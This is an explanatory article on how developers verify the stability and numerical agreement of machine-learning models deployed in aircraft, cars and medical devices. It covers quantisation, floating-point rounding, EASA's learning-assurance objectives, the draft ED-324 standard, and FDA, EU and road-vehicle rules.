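# Verifying the Stability of Deployed Machine-Learning Models in Safety-Critical Systems

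## What an inference model is and what counts as stable

Verifying the stability of a machine-learning model deployed in an aircraft, a car or a medical device means showing that its output does not change unacceptably when its input varies slightly, or when it runs on hardware and software different from those used to train it. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program sets from example data. The best-known kind, the neural network, passes its input through a long sequence of simple operations and may have millions of weights. In conventional software, the code alone determines the behaviour, and engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data as well, so its developers also need evidence about the model itself from proofs, tests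 and measurements.

Developers usually train a model on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) with general-purpose software, but the device that runs it in service has limits on power, memory and response time. They therefore transform the trained model (the function as it stands when training ends) into an inference model, an executable version for the target platform. The target platform comprises the processor, compiler, libraries and settings used in service. Evidence about the trained model does not automatically apply to the inference model.

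Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from European aviation. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing autopilots, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA called the report a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for the evidence that a learned function is fit for use. The report introduced a W-shaped development process, in which developers train and verify a model, then implement it on the target platform and verify it again. It dealt mostly with the first half. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second joint project, which covered the implementation half. EASA has since gathered the definitions in a concept paper on machine-learning guidance, now at Issue 02, which cites the 2020 report for its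 account of instability in training.

### From training to service

Cima and colleagues use a variant of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, as an example. It has about 81,000 weights and gives each of the ten digits a score, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. They estimate that a camera-based object detector for an aircraft would need on the order of 100 million parameters and ten trillion operations per second to process six 12-megapixel images a second. Both models would go through the same steps before entering service.

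The developer first freezes the model, which turns the weights into constants and removes whatever only training needs, such as the gradients used to adjust the weights. Freezing should not change the model's outputs, but some layers compute differently in training and in service. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training and must do nothing afterwards. If the developer exports the model in training mode by mistake, the same weights will produce different outputs.

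The frozen model then goes into an exchange format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which represents the network as a graph of operations and the data flowing between them. The graph may specify a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, without fixing how a particular library carries it out. Cima and colleagues list several ways the training software and the target software can diverge here. They may differ in how they handle edge cases, what a default parameter means, or how they encode the input. These translation mistakes can cause much larger discrepancies than rounding does.

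Optimisation then makes the model faster or smaller. Some optimisations only rearrange the graph. Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations to reduce memory access, and constant folding computes fixed expressions in advance. Cima and colleagues suggest that it might be easy to prove such changes harmless at the level of the graph, though a fused operation may still round at a different point. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, which changes the function the model computes. Cima and colleagues report an experiment in which pruning removed about 30% of the arithmetic from VGG-16, an image classifier, while its error rate on a standard set of small pictures fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. The lower error rate does not show that the pruned network gave the same answer as the original for each picture.

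Quantisation also changes the function. It replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers. A common scheme maps a value *x* to the integer

Q(x) = round(x/s) − z

and recovers an approximation of it as s(Q(x) + z). Here z is an offset and s is the step size. If the developer expects values between α and β and has n bits, then s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1). Suppose that the expected range is 0 to 6 and n is 8. The step is 6/255, or about 0.024, and rounding moves a value by at most half of that, about 0.012. But a value of 9 lies outside the range, and the scheme clips it to 6, which is an error of 3 and 255 times as large. In static quantisation the developer sets the range by running a representative data set through the network and recording the values that occur. Inputs outside that data set may produce values that it never contained.

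A model compiler next turns the graph into low-level code, and a conventional compiler turns that code into machine instructions. Both make choices that affect the last digits of the result. Libraries commonly hold several implementations of the same convolution, and Nvidia's cuDNN can search for the fastest one. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), the conventional compiler can combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. It can also move an intermediate result from a high-precision register into memory, which rounds the result.

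These choices matter because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits of precision, and near 10⁸ the representable numbers lie 8 apart. The sum of 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1, for example, depends on which two terms are added first.

- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, the processor cannot represent −99,999,999, so it rounds the sum in the brackets to −10⁸ and the 1 is lost. The example is extreme, and rounding-error bounds limit how far a real sum can drift, but the same kind of rounding happens in every network. Each unit in the first fully connected layer of the LeNet variant adds 576 products, and a program that adds them from left to right will round at different points from one that adds them in parallel blocks.

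Execution can add further variation. A GPU runs many threads at once, and Cima and colleagues note that this parallelism, combined with floating-point arithmetic, may keep even the trained model from being fully deterministic on its own hardware. On Nvidia GPUs, proprietary software does the final translation into machine instructions, and developers cannot inspect this step.

### Stability and numerical agreement

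Stability concerns one model and two inputs. EASA defines it as keeping a model's input-output relations under small perturbations, and gives a formula. With the bounds written as "at most", the formula is

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ  ⇒  ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, x an input, x′ a slightly altered version of it, and the double bars denote a distance. If the input moves by at most δ, the output moves by at most ε.

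The formula resembles the textbook definition of a continuous function, but for stability the developer fixes both δ and ε to suit the application. The developer sets δ from the disturbances expected in service, such as sensor noise, and ε from what the rest of the system can tolerate. Continuity requires only that for every ε, however small, some δ exists. Practically every standard neural network meets that condition, but it guarantees nothing useful, since the δ may be far smaller than the noise of any real camera. The developer must also choose how to measure distance, because a limit on the change in each pixel and a limit on the total change across the image allow quite different sets of disturbed images.

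The draft standard DIS 24029-3 from ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards organisations, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified perturbations, with no tolerance ε for small changes in output. This suits a classifier, whose answer either stays the same or changes. Read literally, though, the definition would make a distance-estimating model unstable if its estimate shifted by a millimetre.

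Numerical agreement concerns two models and one input. It is the distance between f(x), the output of the trained model, and g(x), the output of the inference model, when both receive exactly the same x. Cima and colleagues rank the possible requirements by strength:

1. The outputs are equal for every input.
2. The outputs differ by less than a fixed amount for every input.
3. The outputs are equal with high probability, or close on average, over the inputs met in operation.

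A small average difference between two models can hide a large difference on one input. If the models agree exactly on 999,999 inputs and differ by 900 on the other, their mean difference over the million is 0.0009.

Stability and agreement with the original model do not imply each other. A faithful copy of an unstable model is just as unstable, and a conversion error that adds a constant to every output breaks agreement without affecting stability. Stability does not imply correctness either, since a model that returns the same answer for every input is perfectly stable.

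### Neighbouring properties

Robustness is how well a model's performance meets the demands of its task under difficult conditions. EASA defines it broadly as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, then separates generalisation to unseen data from robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include fog and snow for a camera, rare combinations of circumstances, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs designed to mislead the model. Usage varies here too. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for neural networks, treats stability as one of several properties within robustness assessment, alongside sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Anyone who calls a model "robust" therefore needs to state which conditions and which measure they mean.

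The stability of the learning algorithm is also a separate property. A learning algorithm is stable if training on slightly different data would produce much the same model. EASA follows the 2020 report in listing replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors as possible disturbances, and it also includes sources such as the random starting values of the weights. Five trained models might disagree on many inputs, yet each could still respond smoothly to sensor noise. Once the developer freezes one of them, its stability depends only on the function it computes.

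The data a deployed model receives can also change gradually. A lens ages, an airport repaints its markings, or a hospital replaces its scanner. The weights stay the same while the typical input moves away from the training data. A stability result for small disturbances does not cover this, because the accumulated shift may exceed δ and an unchanged answer may no longer be correct.

All these properties need a stated range of conditions, which in aviation is given by the operational design domain (ODD). EASA uses this term, which comes from standards for automated driving, for the operating conditions under which the machine-learning part of a system is designed to work. The ODD is a set of parameters with their ranges and distributions, including cases where one parameter's range depends on another's value. For a landing camera, the parameters might include altitude, distance to the runway,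 time of day and visibility. The ODD can be incomplete. In its paper, EASA uses "novelty" only for data that falls within every listed range but would have fallen outside the ODD if the developer had listed one more parameter. The level of detail in an ODD depends partly on the method used to define it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a structured process to a neural network for collision avoidance and reports a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same use had produced.

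### Carrying stability over to the inference model

Suppose that a developer has shown the trained model f to be stable around an input x: for every x′ within δ of x, its output moves by at most ε. Suppose also that the inference model g stays within η of f at x and at every such x′. The change in the inference model's output then breaks into three parts:

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x′) − f(x′)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ η + ε + η

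The inference model's output changes by at most ε + 2η. The η counts twice because the inference model's output may differ from the trained model's in one direction at x and in the opposite direction at x′. For example, a trained model's estimate of an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline might change by at most 0.5 metres under the expected noise. If the inference model's estimate is always within 0.1 metres of the trained model's, it changes by at most 0.7 metres under the same noise.

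The weak point of the argument in practice is the condition on η, which must hold over the whole set of disturbed inputs. Agreement on test samples does not establish this. A developer may run 10,000 images through both models, find no difference above 0.1 metres, and still not know whether the models differ by more on untested images. In the quantisation example, this could happen if no test image pushes an internal value above 6, where it is clipped, but a slightly noisier image does. Comparing the models on samples is still useful for finding conversion errors, which tend to show up on ordinary inputs, but the largest difference found is only a lower limit on η.

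Valot and colleagues use a similar inequality to show only that the inference model passes the same accuracy test as the trained model on the samples of a data set. If the trained model's worst error against the correct answers for those samples is smaller than the permitted error, the remainder is a margin for differences introduced by the implementation. If there is no remainder, the implementation has to reproduce the trained model exactly. The argument does not bound the inference model's response to disturbed inputs outside the data set.

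It also matters whether f stands for the abstract graph, which defines an exact mathematical function, or for an implementation of it. Cima and colleagues insist on separating the two, and they count the version on the training computer as an implementation. If ε comes from a proof about the abstract function in exact arithmetic, η has to measure the distance from that function, because comparing the target's outputs with those of the training computer would leave out the training computer's own rounding. A developer can avoid η altogether by establishing stability directly on the inference model, on its target platform. This requires repeating the work there, and Valot and colleagues regard a complete repetition as one of two extremes that they want to avoid.

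For a classifier, small numerical differences often don't change the result, because only the order of the scores matters. The gap between the two highest scores is called the decision margin. If every score is off by less than half the margin, the top score stays above the midpoint between the two and all the others stay below it, so the classification cannot change. For example, if the digit reader gives 4.2 to "7" and 3.6 to "1", its second choice, the margin is 0.6, and the answer stays "7" as long as each score is off by less than 0.3.

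By the earlier bounds, each of the inference model's scores on a disturbed input differs from the trained model's corresponding score on the original by at most ε + η. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.25. Given the margin, the inference model will therefore answer "7" for every input within δ of the original.

This protection depends on the input, however. Any gradual change from an image that the network classifies as "7" to one that it classifies as "1" passes through a point where the two highest scores are equal, and at that point the smallest rounding difference can change the classification. Therefore, no tolerance above zero can guarantee identical classifications on all inputs. A developer who needs a guarantee has to restrict it to inputs with a large enough margin and decide what the system should do with the rest.

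## What aviation authorities ask an applicant to show

In the European Union, a company that wants approval for an aviation product containing a machine-learning model applies to EASA. EASA's concept paper sets out what the applicant should show about stability and about the step from trained model to inference model. Issue 02 covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). It excludes models that keep learning in service, and the applicant has to confirm that the system cannot do this. The exclusion matters for stability because a stability result holds only for the weights the applicant used to obtain it.

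The paper gives applicants an early view of what EASA may expect. EASA states in the foreword that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and a disclaimer adds that it does not guarantee final approval. EASA writes each requirement as an objective, such as LM-12, that describes a result. Under most objectives it adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is a way to reach that result. These differ from the acceptable means of compliance (AMC) that EASA has formally adopted in EU aviation. An applicant who follows an AMC can normally expect EASA to agree that the product meets the rule, but following an anticipated means carries no such assurance. EASA intends to complete the anticipated means as research, certification projects and industry standards progress.

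The LM objectives cover the learning process and the trained model, and the IMP objectives cover implementation. Ten of these objectives relate most directly to stability and numerical agreement.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness | Input and operating conditions |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model | Input, slightly |
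| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model | Operating conditions |
| IMP-01 | Set tolerances between the outputs of the two models | Implementation |
| IMP-04 | Identify and validate every transformation after training | Form of the model |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the transformations preserved the model's properties | Form of the model and its implementation |
| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between platforms | Hardware and software |
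| IMP-08 | Measure the inference model's performance on the test data | Nothing beyond the test data |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | Input, slightly |
| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model | Operating conditions |

### Limits that the applicant sets

Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the stability and robustness metrics, and their acceptable levels, when planning the training. EASA prescribes no numbers, because the right level generally depends on the use. For the stability metrics, it requires only that the size of the perturbation, δ in the stability formula, should represent the operating conditions in the ODD. For instance, a camera produces noisier images at dusk than at noon, so an applicant whose ODD includes both cannot take δ from noon images alone.

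Because the perturbations depend on the ODD, an applicant who leaves vibration out of the ODD will not test the model against the blur that vibration causes.

The tolerance between the two models' outputs comes under IMP-01, in a list that also includes latency, memory and worst-case execution time. Here too EASA leaves the figure to the applicant. Issue 02 does not state how the tolerance should relate to the stability level set under LM-02, but the inequality in the previous section supplies a relation. Suppose that the rest of the system can accept a change of at most E in the inference model's output, and that the trained model's output changes by at most ε. The tolerance η then has to satisfy

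ε + 2η ≤ E, or η ≤ (E − ε)/2

If E is 1 metre and ε is 0.5 metres, the tolerance can be at most 0.25 metres. An applicant might choose 0.4 metres because the average accuracy stayed good. Both models could then meet their separate limits, but the inference model's error would be guaranteed only to stay within 1.3 metres. Under IMP-03, the applicant also gives the safety assessment any requirements that arise during implementation, so the safety engineers have a chance to notice such a mismatch.

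### Evidence about the trained model

Under EASA's objective LM-12, the applicant verifies the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain (ODD). EASA anticipates that the verification cases will be based on disturbances expected in service, such as sensor noise. They should include nominal conditions, edge cases (one operating parameter takes a rare value), corner cases (several parameters take rare values together) and singular points (the function itself behaves irregularly).

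A finite number of tests cannot cover every point in a continuous range of conditions, so the applicant needs a criterion for having tested enough. EASA gives one for accuracy in LM-16, under which the applicant confirms that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters. If an ODD has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of all ten. But the parameters form only 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, and a single test covers 45 of these. Pairwise coverage can still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens.

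For stability, LM-16 requires only in general terms that the evidence cover the whole operational design domain. It does not specify how to measure coverage, so the applicant has to propose a criterion and persuade EASA that it is adequate.

EASA sets a separate objective for robustness, LM-13. The test cases include snow and fog for a camera, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but may upset the expected behaviour. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective, but adds that in current research they appear to be limited to local evaluations. A local evaluation covers only inputs close to one chosen input, so a proof that no small disturbance of one runway photograph changes the model's answer does not cover a photograph of another runway.

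EASA also suggests using formal tools in a way that doesn't depend on complete proofs. Optimisation tools, such as mixed-integer linear programming, can search for inputs that mislead the model, and the developer can add these inputs to the training data and retrain. Because retraining produces new weights, the applicant would have to verify stability again. EASA notes that going back to improve the model may invalidate the test data set and require a new one. It expected MLEAP, an EU research project on approving machine-learning applications, to help refine the means for LM-13.

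Issue 02 mentions formal methods under LM-13 but not under LM-12, although a local proof can show directly that a model is stable for the input it covers. An applicant who wanted to use such proofs for LM-12 would have to justify them without a matching anticipated means of compliance.

### Changes made after training

Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every transformation made after training and validates its effect on the model's behaviour and performance. The applicant also identifies the software tools and hardware that perform each transformation and validates any assumptions behind that transformation. For conversion to another format, EASA expects the applicant to confirm that it foresees no effect on behaviour.

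EASA treats optimisations differently depending on whether they change the model's behaviour. The applicant deals with those that do (EASA's examples are pruning and quantisation) during the learning process, under another objective, LM-06, so that the verification of the trained model covers them. Optimisations that don't change the behaviour can wait until implementation. EASA's examples of these are the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format (in which every number has the same number of binary digits after the point), and Winograd algorithms, which compute convolutions with fewer multiplications.

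The boundary is not sharp, because changing from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers is both a quantisation and a choice of arithmetic. Similarly, Winograd algorithms match ordinary convolution in exact arithmetic but differ slightly from it in floating point. EASA asks the applicant to take the tolerances from IMP-01 into account for optimisations made during implementation. This suggests treating an optimisation as harmless if it keeps the outputs within tolerance. To apply this test, the applicant has to know the largest deviation the optimisation can cause, and cannot determine this from samples.

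Quantising before verifying the trained model is therefore simpler. The stability evidence then applies to the quantised function, and the later comparison only has to cover conversion, compilation and hardware.

### Preserved properties and inference stability

Under IMP-06, the applicant must first list the model's defined properties, then verify that conversion, optimisation and the development of the inference model have not adversely altered them. For a runway detector, the list might contain its accuracy on the test data and the stability level set under LM-02. Because EASA writes "adversely", an inference model may produce slightly different numbers as long as it keeps the listed properties.

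EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods for IMP-06, and gives formal methods as the example. This is firmer than its comment on robustness, where it only calls formal methods promising, but it does not make them mandatory. The introduction to the same part of the paper also offers the options of analyzing the implementation, or running the same test data through the inference model and obtaining the same results. Issue 02 does not specify whether the comparison on test data would be enough by itself. Like any comparison on samples, it is weak evidence of stability.

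A formal proof for IMP-06 would also differ from the local proofs that EASA discusses under LM-13, which concern one model and a set of neighbouring inputs. An IMP-06 proof would have to show that two models' outputs differ by no more than the tolerance for every input in the set, even with rounding on the target platform.

For IMP-07, the applicant identifies the differences between the hardware and software used in training and those used to verify the inference model, and assesses their possible effects. EASA mentions differences in mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks, and considers analyzing such differences an important way to meet the objective.

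The remaining objectives in the table concern the inference model. Under IMP-08, the applicant measures the inference model's performance on the test data, explains any divergence from the trained model's result and reports the outcome to the safety assessment. Under IMP-10, the applicant verifies the inference model's robustness against a shorter list of cases than under LM-13, because Issue 02 does not repeat the adversarial cases.

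The stability objective, IMP-09, has nearly the same wording as LM-12. It covers fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, while IMP-06 and IMP-07 cover differences in hardware. An inference model can therefore pass IMP-09 even if a conversion error makes all its distance estimates two metres too long. Only a comparison with the trained model exposes this shift. An inference model can also pass that comparison, with every output within the tolerance η of the trained model's output, while its response to noise is as much as 2η larger. A stability test on the inference model could detect this increase.

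### Repeating the verification or carrying it over

EASA waives objective IMP-07 if the applicant performs the complete verification of the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. The applicant can therefore either repeat the verification there or argue that the trained model's properties have carried over.

If the applicant repeats the verification for the target, the results include the effects of its libraries, compiler and processor on the numbers, so the applicant does not have to trace each difference back to the training platform. The running time may be acceptable for tests. A target that processes six images a second will take about 46 hours to process 100 disturbed versions of each of 10,000 images. Proofs are harder to repeat because the verification tool has to model the target's arithmetic, and the developer may not know the order of the operations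 on proprietary hardware.

The exemption applies only to a complete verification. An applicant who measures accuracy on the target but relies on the training platform for evidence of stability must still meet IMP-07. Issue 02 contains no exemption from IMP-06, although results from the target would presumably supply much of the evidence for it.

An applicant who argues that the trained model's properties carried over to the deployed model can keep the evidence from the trained model, including any proofs, and can start work before the target hardware is available. Under the objectives, this argument needs a tolerance (IMP-01), an account of each transformation (IMP-04), evidence that the properties still hold (IMP-06) and an analysis of the platforms (IMP-07). To support stability, the tolerance has to hold for disturbed inputs as well as the original ones.

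IMP-09 applies whichever course the applicant takes, but Issue 02 does not specify the machine on which to verify the inference model's stability, which may leave a gap. Read literally, IMP-07 compares the training platform with the platform used for verification. If the applicant verifies the inference model on the workstation used to train it, the comparison will show no difference, even though the aircraft's hardware may round differently. IMP-11 narrows the gap by requiring tests against the requirements with the model integrated on the target platform, and again within its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. Those tests cover stability on the target only if the applicant has included stability in the requirements.

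### Graphics processors

IMP-05 covers the hardware and software that run the model. For conventional systems, EASA has already accepted AMC 20-115D as guidance for software, AMC 20-152A for hardware and AMC 20-193 for multicore processors. It anticipates that this guidance will be mostly sufficient for machine learning, but notes that the software guidance may need additions on matters such as memory management.

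The hardware guidance covers FPGAs (chips whose circuits the developer configures), ASICs (chips designed for one purpose) and commercial off-the-shelf architectures. According to EASA, it does not account for the peculiarities of GPUs and other AI accelerators, and EASA has yet to develop the specific guidance they will need. EASA cites their very complex interference mechanisms, where parts of a program that run at the same time compete for memory and other shared resources and delay each other in ways that are hard to predict. It also cites non-deterministic pipelining, where the flow of operations through the processor can differ between runs.

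Interference mainly risks making an answer late, whereas a change in the order of operations can alter the answer itself. If a GPU returns 0.51 for an image in one run and 0.49 for the same image in the next, the inference model's output does not depend on its input alone. One run per test case is then not enough to establish that the model is stable or that it agrees with the trained model. An applicant could force a fixed order of operations, or measure the spread over many runs and include it in the tolerance. Issue 02 does not state which of these EASA would accept, so an applicant who chooses a GPU has to agree on a method with EASA for that project.

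### From concept paper to regulation

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, dates Issue 02 to 6 March 2024 and describes a "consolidation phase" from 2024 to 2027, in which EASA extends the guidance and begins to turn it into rules. In the meantime, EASA can apply the concept papers to individual projects by referring to them in a certification review item, which records how EASA and an applicant will handle a particular issue. EASA has also reported that it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a product with features that existing rules do not cover. A special condition binds the applicant for that product, but does not make the anticipated means generally accepted.

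The rulemaking task, RMT.0742, builds on Issue 02. EASA says the task affects several regulations, including those on aircrew, air traffic control, drone airspace and aerodromes. The task's first product was a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the notice covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. If EASA adopts these, applicants would have formally accepted means of compliance, which Issue 02 could not provide.

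The NPA also responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA must bring into aviation rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. An unofficial summary, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn in service among the NPA's exclusions.

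Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them, so the NPA is still a proposal. EASA's public summary describes the NPA's purpose and legal basis but does not mention the stability objectives, so an applicant cannot tell from it whether the wording of LM-12 or IMP-09 has been confirmed or replaced.

EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA describes the new issue as completing the technical scope of its plan. It adds reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present. The announcement mentions no change to the stability objectives, but it is a short notice about scope and might not list a revised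 tolerance clause or a new means of compliance. An applicant working from Issue 02 would need to compare the individual objectives in the two issues to find any such changes.

The paper's legal standing appears unchanged. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, quotes the statement that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA (2026) still referred to Issue 03 as proposed in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified that the model generalises and is robust. These questions are broader than the objectives in Issue 02 and do not separate the trained model from the inference model.

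### The draft industry standard and the FAA

Aviation authorities often leave detailed methods to industry standards, which they then recognise. The standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is in preparation. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its US-based counterpart, has worked on the subject since 2019.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, gives the scope of the first issue. That issue covers airborne and air traffic systems, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. Developers may use it only up to development assurance level (DAL) C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems, AL 3 and SWAL 2. Aviation has five DALs, based on how serious the effects of a failure would be, and this limit excludes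 the two strictest, level A for failures that could be catastrophic and level B for hazardous ones. The standard would not cover a landing system whose undetected error could cause a crash unless the design contained the error by other means, such as an independent monitor.

The presentation does not give a criterion for how closely the inference model must replicate the trained model. One slide states that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On the same slide, the committee classes graphics processors (GPUs), sensors and memory devices as "random hardware", which presumably means that engineers handle their failures statistically, as they do for other components that can break down by chance. Statistical treatment suits a memory chip that fails once in many thousand hours, but not a GPU library that adds numbers in a different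 order from the training software, because the library can produce the same deviation every time the input occurs. Non-deterministic pipelining, which concerns EASA, differs from both cases because the variation can occur in a processor that is working normally.

The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation that August. At that point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for two further reports, one of supporting information and one on use cases, is 30 June 2027, so developers may have the standard six months before they have the committee's worked examples.

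Once published, ED-324/ARP6983 would become an accepted means of compliance only if authorities recognised it. EASA recognises the current airborne software standard, ED-12C/DO-178C, through AMC 20-115D, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so through its advisory circular AC 20-115D. The committee presented the seventh draft of ED-324/ARP6983 at an FAA technical exchange meeting in August 2025, but the slides are the committee's work and do not commit the FAA to accepting the standard or adopting EASA's objectives. Until the FAA recognises a method for showing that an inference model is stable, an applicant in the United States has to agree on one with the agency for each project.

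## What medical, road and general AI rules ask for

EASA distinguishes a model's stability from the differences caused by converting it or moving it to new hardware. Rules for medical devices, cars and AI in general mostly require reliable performance in use, and developers have to work out whether that includes stability, numerical agreement or both.

The texts also differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope. Guidance describes how an authority currently expects developers to comply, but a developer can propose another way. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an authority requires it. The European Union also has harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

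### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling many medical devices of moderate or high risk. Since February 2026, the FDA's binding quality-system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical-device quality management. The standard requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative product, such as an early production unit, so testing only the trained model on a development workstation doesn't validate the device. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to compare the workstation's outputs with the device's.

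The FDA's most specific text on machine learning is the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), which recommends what to include in a marketing submission. *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists a device description, performance validation, a risk management plan and labelling that explains the software's limitations. The summary mentions neither a stability test nor a comparison of the trained and inference models, but it is short and may omit such details.

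The FDA has yet to finish the guidance. The final version is on the agency's "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. Even when final, it would not be binding, because FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes this FDA statement in an article on *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final guidance on changes that a manufacturer plans in advance.

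Manufacturers of measuring devices already divide consistency into repeatability and reproducibility, and performance validation can include both. Repeatability is the agreement between results under the same conditions, such as two scans of one patient on one scanner within a few minutes. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when a condition changes, such as the scanner, operator or hospital.

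Neither term means quite the same as stability or numerical agreement. Suppose that a model measures the diameter of a nodule in a patient's lung:

- Two scans on one scanner give 8.1 and 8.3 mm.
- A scan on another company's scanner gives 8.9 mm.
- The first scan, replayed from its stored file on the development workstation, gives 8.2 mm instead of the hospital computer's 8.1 mm.

The 0.2 mm difference between the two scans on one scanner is evidence about stability because the input changed only slightly, although the patient may have breathed in more deeply for the second scan, which could account for part of the difference. The 0.8 mm difference between scanners also reflects a change of input, but that change may be larger than any δ that a stability claim covers. Only the 0.1 mm difference, from the replayed file, measures numerical agreement. A study that runs every scan on the same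 computer can't detect it, however many scanners the study includes.

The international principles of good machine learning practice are more general, and they are advisory. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten of them in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national authorities coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025. One principle is that testing should demonstrate the device's performance in clinically relevant conditions. The 2021 text lists measurement inputs as something to consider, so a test plan based on it could cover scanner noise, but the text does not mention agreement between results from different computers.

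The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding and more relevant to model stability. Under its general safety requirements, software must be designed to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The manufacturer must also state the minimum hardware needed to run the software as intended and, if the software is for mobile devices, take the platform's features into account.

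The hardware requirement matters most for software that a hospital installs on its own computers. If the manufacturer's minimum specification allows two families of graphics processor, the claimed performance has to hold on both. The Regulation sets no limit on how much results may differ between them and specifies no method for comparing them. A manufacturer could comply by measuring accuracy on each processor separately, without checking whether both give the same answer for a particular patient.

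### Road vehicles

A car manufacturer in the European Union needs type approval, in which an authority confirms that a type of vehicle meets the technical rules. Since 2022, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set binding rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The authority assesses the driving system as a whole by auditing the manufacturer's safety management and testing the vehicle. The regulation has no separate stability criterion for the machine-learning models inside the system.

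The detailed material is in voluntary standards. The one specific to machine learning is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO issues to meet an urgent need, with less formal agreement than a full international standard has. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its scope lists three sources of dangerous behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

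Two older standards cover related ground. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, because the system's intended function is not good enough for the situation. A single missed pedestrian could belong under either standard:

- Ordinary sensor noise makes the trained model miss the pedestrian in one frame out of five. Every component is working as designed, so this is an output insufficiency and falls within the subject of ISO 21448.
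- The trained model finds the pedestrian, but a converter has applied the wrong default setting and the inference model does not. This is a systematic error, which will recur with the same input, and ISO 26262 applies.
- A memory cell in the car's processor flips one bit of a weight. This is a random hardware error, which ISO 26262 also covers.

Rounding differences are harder to classify. An optimised library may add numbers in a different order by design, and the change may matter only when two scores are nearly equal. An engineer could attribute the problem to the library or to the model's narrow decision margin. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of cause, so the manufacturer can address the problem in one safety argument.

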